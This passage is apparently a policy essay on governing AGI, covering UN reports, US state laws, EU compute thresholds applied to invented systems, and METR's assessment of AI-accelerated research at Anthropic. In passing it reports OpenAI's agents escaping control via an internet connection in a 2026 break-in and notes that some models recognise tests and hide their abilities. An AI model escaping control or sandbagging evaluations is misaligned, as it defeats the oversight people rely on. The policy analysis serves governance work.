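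The February 2026 edition found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It used the term to mean AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That is more serious than the July break-in, in which people stopped OpenAI's models, but the incident showed that some of the ingredients were already present five months after the report. The UN panel's brief is therefore the better guide to this risk in late 2026, while the February report covers a wider range of dangers in more detail.

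### What governments did with the UN's findings

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was less restrained than the panel, telling governments "Do not wait" in his remarks at the launch of the July report (United Nations, 2026).

The following week, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the General Assembly had created alongside the panel. All 193 UN members could take part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that more than 3,000 people attended. The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs and placed no obligations on anyone.

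The chairs found four areas of emerging agreement. The first two concern AI's promise for development and the unequal distribution of computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These subjects have little to do with controlling AGI, but many governments care about them more. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

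The governments' ranking is understandable, since the panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government that cannot test a model or hire people who understand it will have little influence over AGI, whatever a treaty allows it to do. Because of the ranking, the UN may also spend much of its limited time on other matters. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, while the panel has a three-year term.

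The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AGI, are building their own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In June it had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which now has 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Neither initiative appears to place safety duties on frontier developers.

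The G7 group of rich democracies has an older voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can report through the OECD on how they follow the code. G7 ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in their June statements.

### Two opposite plans for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was the first of these official bodies to make AGI its main recommendation. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, and congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission urged Congress to fund a race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

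The commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power.

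The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched people in every domain would meet the first part of this definition, but to meet the second it would have to reach the top level of the scale by Morris and colleagues, which most people would call superintelligence. The officials running the programme could not have used this definition to tell when they had finished.

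The commission also gave little evidence that a race exists. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report and found almost no evidence in it that the Chinese government was running an AGI programme. China's public investment in AI is large, but funding chatbots and factory robots is not a national effort to build AGI.

Six months later, in May 2025, another group of experts proposed almost the reverse. The Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents, had asked them for a report on AGI. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, chaired the group. Its members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, a Chinese policy scholar.

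Their report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats AGI as AI that would match or exceed people across cognitive tasks, and warns that it could arrive within the decade. They expected competition between countries and companies to make its development more dangerous. They asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

1. A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments of dangers.
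2. An international certification system would check whether AGI systems were secure and trustworthy.
3. A UN framework convention on AGI would sort risks into tiers. Lower tiers might need common standards or licences, while the highest might need joint international research facilities or limits that nobody could cross.
4. A feasibility study would consider whether the UN needs an agency for AGI.

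What an official report says depends heavily on its mandate. Bengio helped recommend a treaty to the former presidents, but the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, both of which he leads, recommend nothing because they were given a different job. A reader who compared the documents without knowing this might think that scientists had become less worried.

### California's case for gathering evidence through law

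After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom consulted the experts who wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025. The report covers foundation models, especially the most capable ones, and does not base its recommendations on a definition of AGI.

The report says that policy should follow evidence, but that the state should not wait for a disaster to provide it. It points out that nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm, and that policymakers can also learn from experiments, simulations and the history of other industries. It gives tobacco as an example of what to avoid, because companies knew about the dangers of smoking long before the public did.

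They therefore recommended laws that would make more information available. Developers would disclose more about their safety practices and testing, and report adverse events to the government. The laws would also protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. They advised against relying on training compute alone to decide which models a law covers, and wanted the state to be able to update its thresholds as the technology changed.

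### Whether to race, license or gather evidence

The argument for racing to build AGI assumes that the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage and could control what it had built. The lasting advantage is plausible, since a system that could do AI research might help its owner stay ahead. But a country that lost control of its AGI would gain little from being first, and the assumption that it could keep control looks weaker than it did in 2024. The UN panel's brief found that people cannot be sure of keeping even today's agents under control.

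Racing could also provoke the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state would probably try to sabotage a rival's project if it saw that rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI. In *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, law professors Martin and Kelly argue that competition also makes it more likely that someone will first reach AGI on internet-connected computers, without adequate precautions. They wrote in October 2025, before OpenAI's models escaped through an internet connection.

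Supporters of a race raise the serious objection that a treaty restrains only those who obey it. If the United States slowed down and China secretly did not, America could lose its lead and the world would still get AGI. Martin and Kelly accept that limits on AGI would be far harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. But they argue that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties despite weak verification, has significantly reduced the danger from biological weapons.

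The Biological Weapons Convention is not a very reassuring precedent for an AGI treaty, because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years. A treaty of this sort may stop most countries and make cheating shameful, but supporters of a race to build AGI worry about one determined rival. An AGI treaty would probably need better verification, such as inspections of large data centres, before either side trusted it.

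Martin and Kelly's more practical suggestion is to keep the treaty narrow and start with the few countries that lead in AI. It would cover only the conditions in which companies develop the most advanced models, plus reporting and verification. About 90% of the largest clusters' computing power is in the United States and China, so an agreement between them would cover much of the problem. It would also be the hardest agreement to get, since President Trump sees superintelligence as a race to be won.

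Gathering evidence first is much easier to agree on, but it can become an excuse for delay. How long a government can safely wait depends on how fast AI improves and whether mistakes are reversible. Waiting a year to regulate a biased recruitment tool would harm some applicants, but the state could compensate them later. The same delay in regulating a model that might escape for good could be a permanent mistake that compensation would not fix.

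California's approach avoids some of this problem because it gives developers duties while the evidence is still coming in. It is also compatible with licensing later, since a regulator would need the information developers disclose to judge applications. But disclosure rules only help if someone has the power to act on what is disclosed. If a company reported in good faith that it could no longer control its newest model, California's frontier AI law would not let the state order the model shut down.

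### A search for AGI in national policies

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, May 2025) found that official documents on AI seldom mentioned AGI, and that none of those from the 11 countries it covered addressed the subject. The team, mostly from the Athens University of Economics and Business, studied documents from Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as from the EU and international bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe.

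The researchers compared how each document dealt with risk, transparency and auditing, and measured how often ten keywords appeared as a share of all its words. "Risk" made up 0.885% of the words in the EU's AI Act and 0.046% of those in the Chinese documents. AGI was not among the ten keywords, and the researchers do not explain how they searched for it.

The sample also limits the finding. It includes only countries whose documents were freely available online, and it mixes laws with bills, strategies and press reports. Its documents for the United States are two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, where nobody would expect a policy on AGI. Russia's national strategy, which is in the sample, does discuss "universal (strong)" AI that could solve varied tasks, and think and adapt as a person does. This is AGI under another name, so the finding is better supported as a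 claim about the term than about the idea.

Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may not mention AGI because they think existing laws are adequate, or because they think special laws will be necessary only once AGI exists. It seems at least as likely that legislators were already regulating the same models under other names. For example, the AI Act's recital on alignment and self-replication, which was in the sample, covers the usual worries about AGI without using the term.

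The paper's hopeful forecast that the law would keep up is based on academic articles about AI law increasing faster than articles about AGI. It uses 1,639 articles on AI law and 1,015 on AGI from a single database, with curves fitted to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2024. The curve for AI law explains 98.5% of the variation, but it is a fifth-degree polynomial with six adjustable numbers for only ten data points, so it would fit almost any steady rise and is a poor guide to the future. An increase in articles about AI law also does not mean that more laws are being passed.

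The finding was soon out of date for the United States. In December 2025 Congress passed the defence act that set up a committee to study AGI, and the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence. British ministers have since answered questions in Parliament on both subjects. But the main frontier AI laws enacted since the study, in California, New York and Illinois, do not use the term AGI.

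### Which recommendations became law

| Recommendation | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an AI system | OECD | In the EU's AI Act and, with changes, California's SB 53 |
| Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection | California's experts | Law in California since January 2026 |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | California's experts | Not in SB 53 |
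| A national programme to race to AGI | US-China commission | Not enacted |
| A global AGI observatory | Experts for the Council of Presidents | Partly covered by the UN panel, which studies all non-military AI |
| A UN convention on AGI, certification and an agency | Experts for the Council of Presidents | None exists |

California's experts had the most success, partly because the governor had asked for their advice and a senator already had a bill that could include it. Their recommendations also required little change from the leading companies, since many already published safety policies. SB 53's yearly review of its definitions follows their advice, but its revenue test does not.

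The US-China commission got part of what it wanted, but not the AGI programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission gives scientists AI tools and computing power through the Department of Energy, and its stated purpose is scientific discovery. The committee that Congress created in the defence act can plan for AGI and study what America's rivals are doing, but it has no mandate to build AGI.

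The General Assembly set up its scientific panel and Dialogue three months after the former presidents' experts reported, but their report was probably not the reason, because governments had already agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The panel's next annual report is due before the Dialogue meets in May 2027. Under the panel's present mandate, that report again cannot recommend a treaty.

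## Would these laws reach a system that can learn any task?

Most of these laws would reach a system that can learn any task if a large company released it to the public. They would do much less about a small firm that built one from an open model, or a developer that kept one for its own research. No law in force bases its main duties on whether a system can learn any task, so whether a law applies usually depends on training compute, revenue and release.

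The table applies these laws to three invented systems. Each can learn any intellectual task a person can and comes from an American company that does business in Europe and Asia. The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they had already taken effect. It leaves out Britain and Japan because they have no binding rules for developers that would depend on the details of these systems.

| | Released model, 1.1 × 10^26 in total | Learning agent from a small firm, 8.1 × 10^25 | Unreleased research model, 3 × 10^26 |
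|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the stricter tier | The original developer, yes; the small firm, probably not | Disputed |
| California, New York, Illinois | Yes, if all the reinforcement learning counts | No | Yes, but the main duties require revenue over $500 million |
| South Korea's safety duties | Yes, on the same count | Probably not | Disputed |
| China's service rules | Yes, if offered to the public there | Yes, if offered to the public there | No |
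| Executive Order 14409 | Only if it meets a classified hacking threshold, and then voluntarily | The same | Little effect without a release |

### A released model that passes 10^26 in two stages

The first model uses 6 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, or 1.1 × 10^26 in total, the same figures used earlier to illustrate California's law. The initial training alone puts it in the EU's stricter tier. It passes the 10^26 threshold in the American states and South Korea only when the two amounts are added together.

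The second stage can arguably be counted in more than one way, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from some of them. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, it spends 20 operations per parameter on generation for every 6 on training. If only the training operations count, the second stage comes to 6/26 of its full compute, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the model's total falls to 7.2 × 10^25.

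This narrow count seems wrong because SB 53 refers to computing *for* reinforcement learning, and the model could not learn without generating the attempts. But the statute isn't explicit about this, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to argue for the narrow count.

The model's ability to learn any task doesn't affect whether the state laws cover its developer. They would also cover the developer of a mediocre chatbot trained with the same compute.

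### A learning agent built on someone else's open model

The second firm earns $20 million a year. It takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, adds 10^24 of its own, and sells an agent that keeps learning from its customers' work. The total is 8.1 × 10^25 operations, below the state laws' threshold of 10^26, so neither the firm nor the original developer has a frontier model under those laws. Even if the open model had passed the threshold, the firm would probably not count as a frontier developer, and its revenue is far below the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties.

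In the EU, the original developer owes all the systemic-risk duties, because open models at that level get no exemption. The firm takes on such duties only if it significantly changes the model, and the Commission's guide is a third of the original compute:

8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25

The firm has used about a twenty-seventh of that limit. If it didn't know the original figure, the limit would drop to 3.3 × 10^24, which is still more than three times what it used. It could add 10^24 operations every month for over two years before passing the higher limit.

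This is the most doubtful answer in the table, because the one-third figure is only indicative. A firm that turned an ordinary language model into an agent able to learn any job would surely have changed the model's capabilities significantly. The Commission could therefore treat the firm as a provider despite its own figure, though the firm could reasonably complain that it had relied on the guidance.

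### A research model that never leaves the company

The third developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and 30 times the EU's, and uses it only for AI research.

In California, a developer with enough revenue would have to cover the model in its framework and in its confidential summaries to the state. An investor-funded lab without that much revenue would only have to report critical safety incidents. Neither would have to publish a transparency report on the model.

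The EU's position depends on the unsettled question of whether the Act covers models that never reach the market. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company also sold models in Europe that the research model had helped to build. The Commission could then argue that the internal use was essential to providing a service to others. The company would reply that the Act exempts this kind of research.

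A similar doubt applies in South Korea, where the duties may cover only companies that *provide* AI to someone.

### Whether any general system would meet the current definitions

Legislators may not need to mention AGI, because any system general enough to be called that would meet the tests they already use. The EU's definition depends on generality. The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 operations in the stricter tier, and one of its criteria is how well the model learns new tasks. The American definition of a foundation model also requires that it be adaptable to many tasks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any current US state law. The first system that can learn anything will probably come from one of the few companies that spend the most on training, which would put it above every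 compute threshold.

This is a good argument about the first such system, if a leading company releases it. Courts also wouldn't have to decide what intelligence is.

The California and EU definitions describe how companies build models today. A system that learned mostly by trial and error in simulated worlds might not be "trained on a broad data set", so it might not count as a foundation model in California. A system that knew little when first switched on, but could learn any task within a week, might not yet be "capable" of performing many tasks competently, as the EU requires. Under Murray Shanahan's definition, that system would be AGI from the first day. A court could read "capable" to include what a system can learn, but that is not the obvious reading.

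Meeting the definition of a model is also not enough for a law to apply. The learning agent and the research model are clearly general, but some of the laws don't cover them because of who did the training, how much the company earns, or whether it released anything.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The third case is close to what leading developers already do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company has not reached full recursive self-improvement, but warns that it may arrive before most institutions are ready and could increase the risk of losing control.

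The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves.

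Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

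Anthropic therefore seems likely to have sped up, but the size of the speedup is much less certain. A relatively slow period before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it is.

Readers cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing.

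That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might well speed up the race. But it means the public learns only what a company allows about how close that company is to self-improving AI. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

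An earlier exchange shows how much the private evidence can matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The two versions are compatible but leave rather different impressions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

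Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks from reading METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

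### How much faster the researchers may be working

Cotra argues that if models are improving twice as fast, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
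2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, their labour must speed up by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but in informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the exponent would be 1.5 instead of 2, and the range would be roughly 3 to 5.

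Even the cautious estimates create a problem for laws that require reports or audits at fixed intervals. If progress is now twice as fast, each of California's quarterly summaries covers what used to be six months of progress, and each yearly audit in Illinois will cover what used to be two years of it. California's summaries also deal only with catastrophic risk. A developer that had doubled its pace would not clearly have to mention it, because faster research does not by itself cause deaths or property damage.

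Regulators who watch only released models may not notice a lasting increase in the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump in ability, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the public models alone. That explanation fails once unreleased models are included.

### Duties that begin before release

One fix is to require developers to give notice and write a safety plan before training starts. The EU's notification rule does part of this, and SB 1047 would have gone further. But nobody knows in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, so a plan written before training may contain little more than general promises.

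Another option is to treat a model's launch inside the company as a release. METR recorded the day when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, and a law could require a full risk assessment by that date. Developers would object that they use many experimental versions and that each assessment would slow their research. They could also delay the official internal launch by giving a model to just under half the staff. A better rule might count access by any team that uses the model to build its successor as a release.

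This seems the more useful of the two, because the model already exists and evaluators can test it before it has done much work. Outsiders would still have to rely on the developer's account unless someone had a right to see the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report. A regulator with permanent access would not need a subpoena each time, but its files would be very valuable to rival companies and foreign spies.

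### Compute as a measure of capability

Compute thresholds have several advantages. A developer can predict before training how much compute it will use, an inspector can check that figure against the chips used and how long they ran, and most universities and small companies fall well below the threshold. If two models are built the same way, the one trained with more compute is usually more capable.

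But METR's assessment is evidence that the link between compute and ability is weakening. Anthropic's models improved faster even though their compute did not grow faster, so each operation probably produced more ability than before. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match the research model's abilities after two years with 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the American threshold.

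Distillation is a quicker way to get below the compute threshold. The developer of the research model could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model on the research model's outputs, then sell the smaller model. California would not require a transparency report on either model, because the large one is unreleased and the small one is not a frontier model. EU rules would cover the small one unless the developer kept its training compute, including the compute used to generate any private training data, below 10^25 operations.

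None of the thresholds includes the computation a model uses while it works, although GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a model's settings and the software around it can affect its performance. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's informal estimate that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. If that is even roughly right, a developer may get far more out of a model than its customers can.

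### Triggers based on tested capability

Laws could instead regulate models according to what they can do. Executive Order 14409 already does this for hacking, but only for companies that take part. A rule based on capability would cover small, distilled or very efficient models that compute thresholds miss.

It would also be harder to apply. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that any set of tests may miss new kinds of failure and that developers might tune their models to pass without making them safer. Heavy testing can also favour the largest companies, which can absorb the cost. Tests are even less reliable for a system that learns, because it may fail a test one day and pass it a few days later. It might also recognise the test and hide its abilities, which some current models have done.

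Testers also need some independence. The Federation of American Scientists article on the executive order compares its plan for outside assessors to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, and acknowledges that the assessors would add time and expense.

Combining a compute threshold with testing would probably work best. Lawmakers could require tests for models above a fairly low threshold and base the developer's duties on the results. The EU's scheme is already close to this, except that crossing its 10^25 threshold is enough to trigger the stricter duties. The main drawback would be that developers had to test some models that turned out to be harmless.

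### Systems that learn after their assessment

An assessment describes a system on a particular day. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, and the EU's Code requires regular updates for the most capable models. Neither rule fits an agent that changes a little every day. Each change may be too small to count as substantial, even if the agent is quite different after a year. China's reviewers can test a chatbot with a thousand questions before launch, but if it kept learning from its users, the version they tested would soon be out of date.

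Training compute is a particularly poor way to decide which of these systems the law should cover, because many agents learn by writing notes to a memory and reading them later, without changing the model's parameters. This uses no training compute, so an agent could learn an entire profession without getting any closer to a legal threshold. Copies of an agent may also develop differently. If the small firm has 5,000 customers and each one's agent learns separately, the firm will soon have 5,000 different systems that nobody has assessed.

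Legislators could require firms to retest agents at fixed intervals, or whenever an agent gains an ability that its last assessment had ruled out. They could also require firms to keep old versions to undo dangerous learning. Curl and Rozenshtein think that static evaluations quickly become obsolete, which supports regular retesting. But a firm with $20 million in revenue cannot test thousands of agents thoroughly. It could test a random sample, as food inspectors do, or limit what each agent may learn without approval, though such limits would remove some of the product's value to customers.

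### Many agents acting together

The compute thresholds apply to one model at a time. A group of 20 agents from different companies could each use a different model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. Training the models would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total, yet each model would be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the American one. None of these laws applies a threshold to the combined total. If the group can do something that none of its members can, no developer's assessment of its own model will show it.

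Groups of agents are already common inside companies. Anthropic describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents were out of control. When all the agents run on one company's model, that company can test them together, as the UN's scientific panel recommends for deployed systems in general.

A group of agents from different companies is harder to regulate because no single company controls it. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend aiming rules at whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, which here would often be the business that deploys the agents. That business could limit the agents' permissions and record what they do. But it may not understand the models well, and agents that meet by chance on the internet have no common operator. Courts would also have trouble deciding which company's agent caused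 an accident.

### Company-based rules and small developers

Some of these problems would disappear if the law regulated a company's conduct as a whole. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in favour of *entity-based regulation*, which attaches duties to the developer rather than to particular models. However it trained its models, a company would then have to manage the risks from its research, security and internal use. Officials would not have to decide which version of a learning system counted as new.

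The state laws partly do this through their revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act would add a test of spending on AI. Either test would cover the research model if its developer had enough revenue or spent enough on AI, and spending is the better measure for a lab with no product. Neither would cover the firm with the learning agent. Lowering the threshold to $20 million would cover that firm, but also many harmless software companies.

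Rules could fill part of this gap by requiring the open model's developer to test, before publishing it, what others might turn it into, including an agent that keeps learning. The EU already requires this developer to assess systemic risks, but the American states don't, because the model's training compute falls short of 10^26 operations. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that it may be unfair to blame a model's creators for a failure in one of hundreds of applications built on it. That objection applies more to making the creators pay for the harm than to requiring tests.

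### Military use

If the developer built the research model solely for a defence ministry, the EU's rules would probably not apply. Under California law, the company would still be a frontier developer, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The developer could therefore leave the Pentagon's lawful use of the model out of its assessments, even though a military system might have access to weapons.

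Governments are unlikely to let a civilian regulator inspect such systems. They could instead require an equivalent assessment by people with security clearance and report the results to a legislative committee. The Defense Department's new steering committee could recommend this, although its members come from the organisation that would use the AI. Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch, while publishing the results could show an enemy how to defeat the system.

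### Disclosure without a level of acceptable risk

Suppose the developer of the first system finds a 5% chance that its model will escape control. California requires a large developer to summarise that finding when it releases the model. It has to hold the model back only if its own framework requires this. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, complains that a company could comply with the law by announcing that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

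ARI accepts SB 53 as a first step but wants any federal law to add outside verification, minimum standards, a way to update its coverage, and emergency powers. Agencies would base the standards partly on the best practices in companies' own commitments. At least one developer will already have shown that each practice is feasible, but if every company has neglected a danger, there will be no good practice to copy.

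Politics may be a larger obstacle. ARI pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a better model because it would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but New York has since removed that rule. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while those close to industry practice have become law. None of the newer bills it compared includes SB 1047's requirement for a way to shut a model down. But Illinois made audits compulsory with very little opposition, so legislators will sometimes accept requirements that go beyond disclosure.

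Curl and Rozenshtein object that "safe enough" is extremely difficult to define. They are right if "safe enough" has to mean a maximum probability of disaster, which nobody can calculate reliably for a system that can learn any task. A law could start with narrower conditions. For example, it could let a company use or release a model only if independent testers had tried and failed to make it copy itself out of a secure environment, and the company had shown that it could shut down every running copy. Passing would not prove that the model was safe, and the testers would have to keep changing their methods so that developers could not prepare for them.
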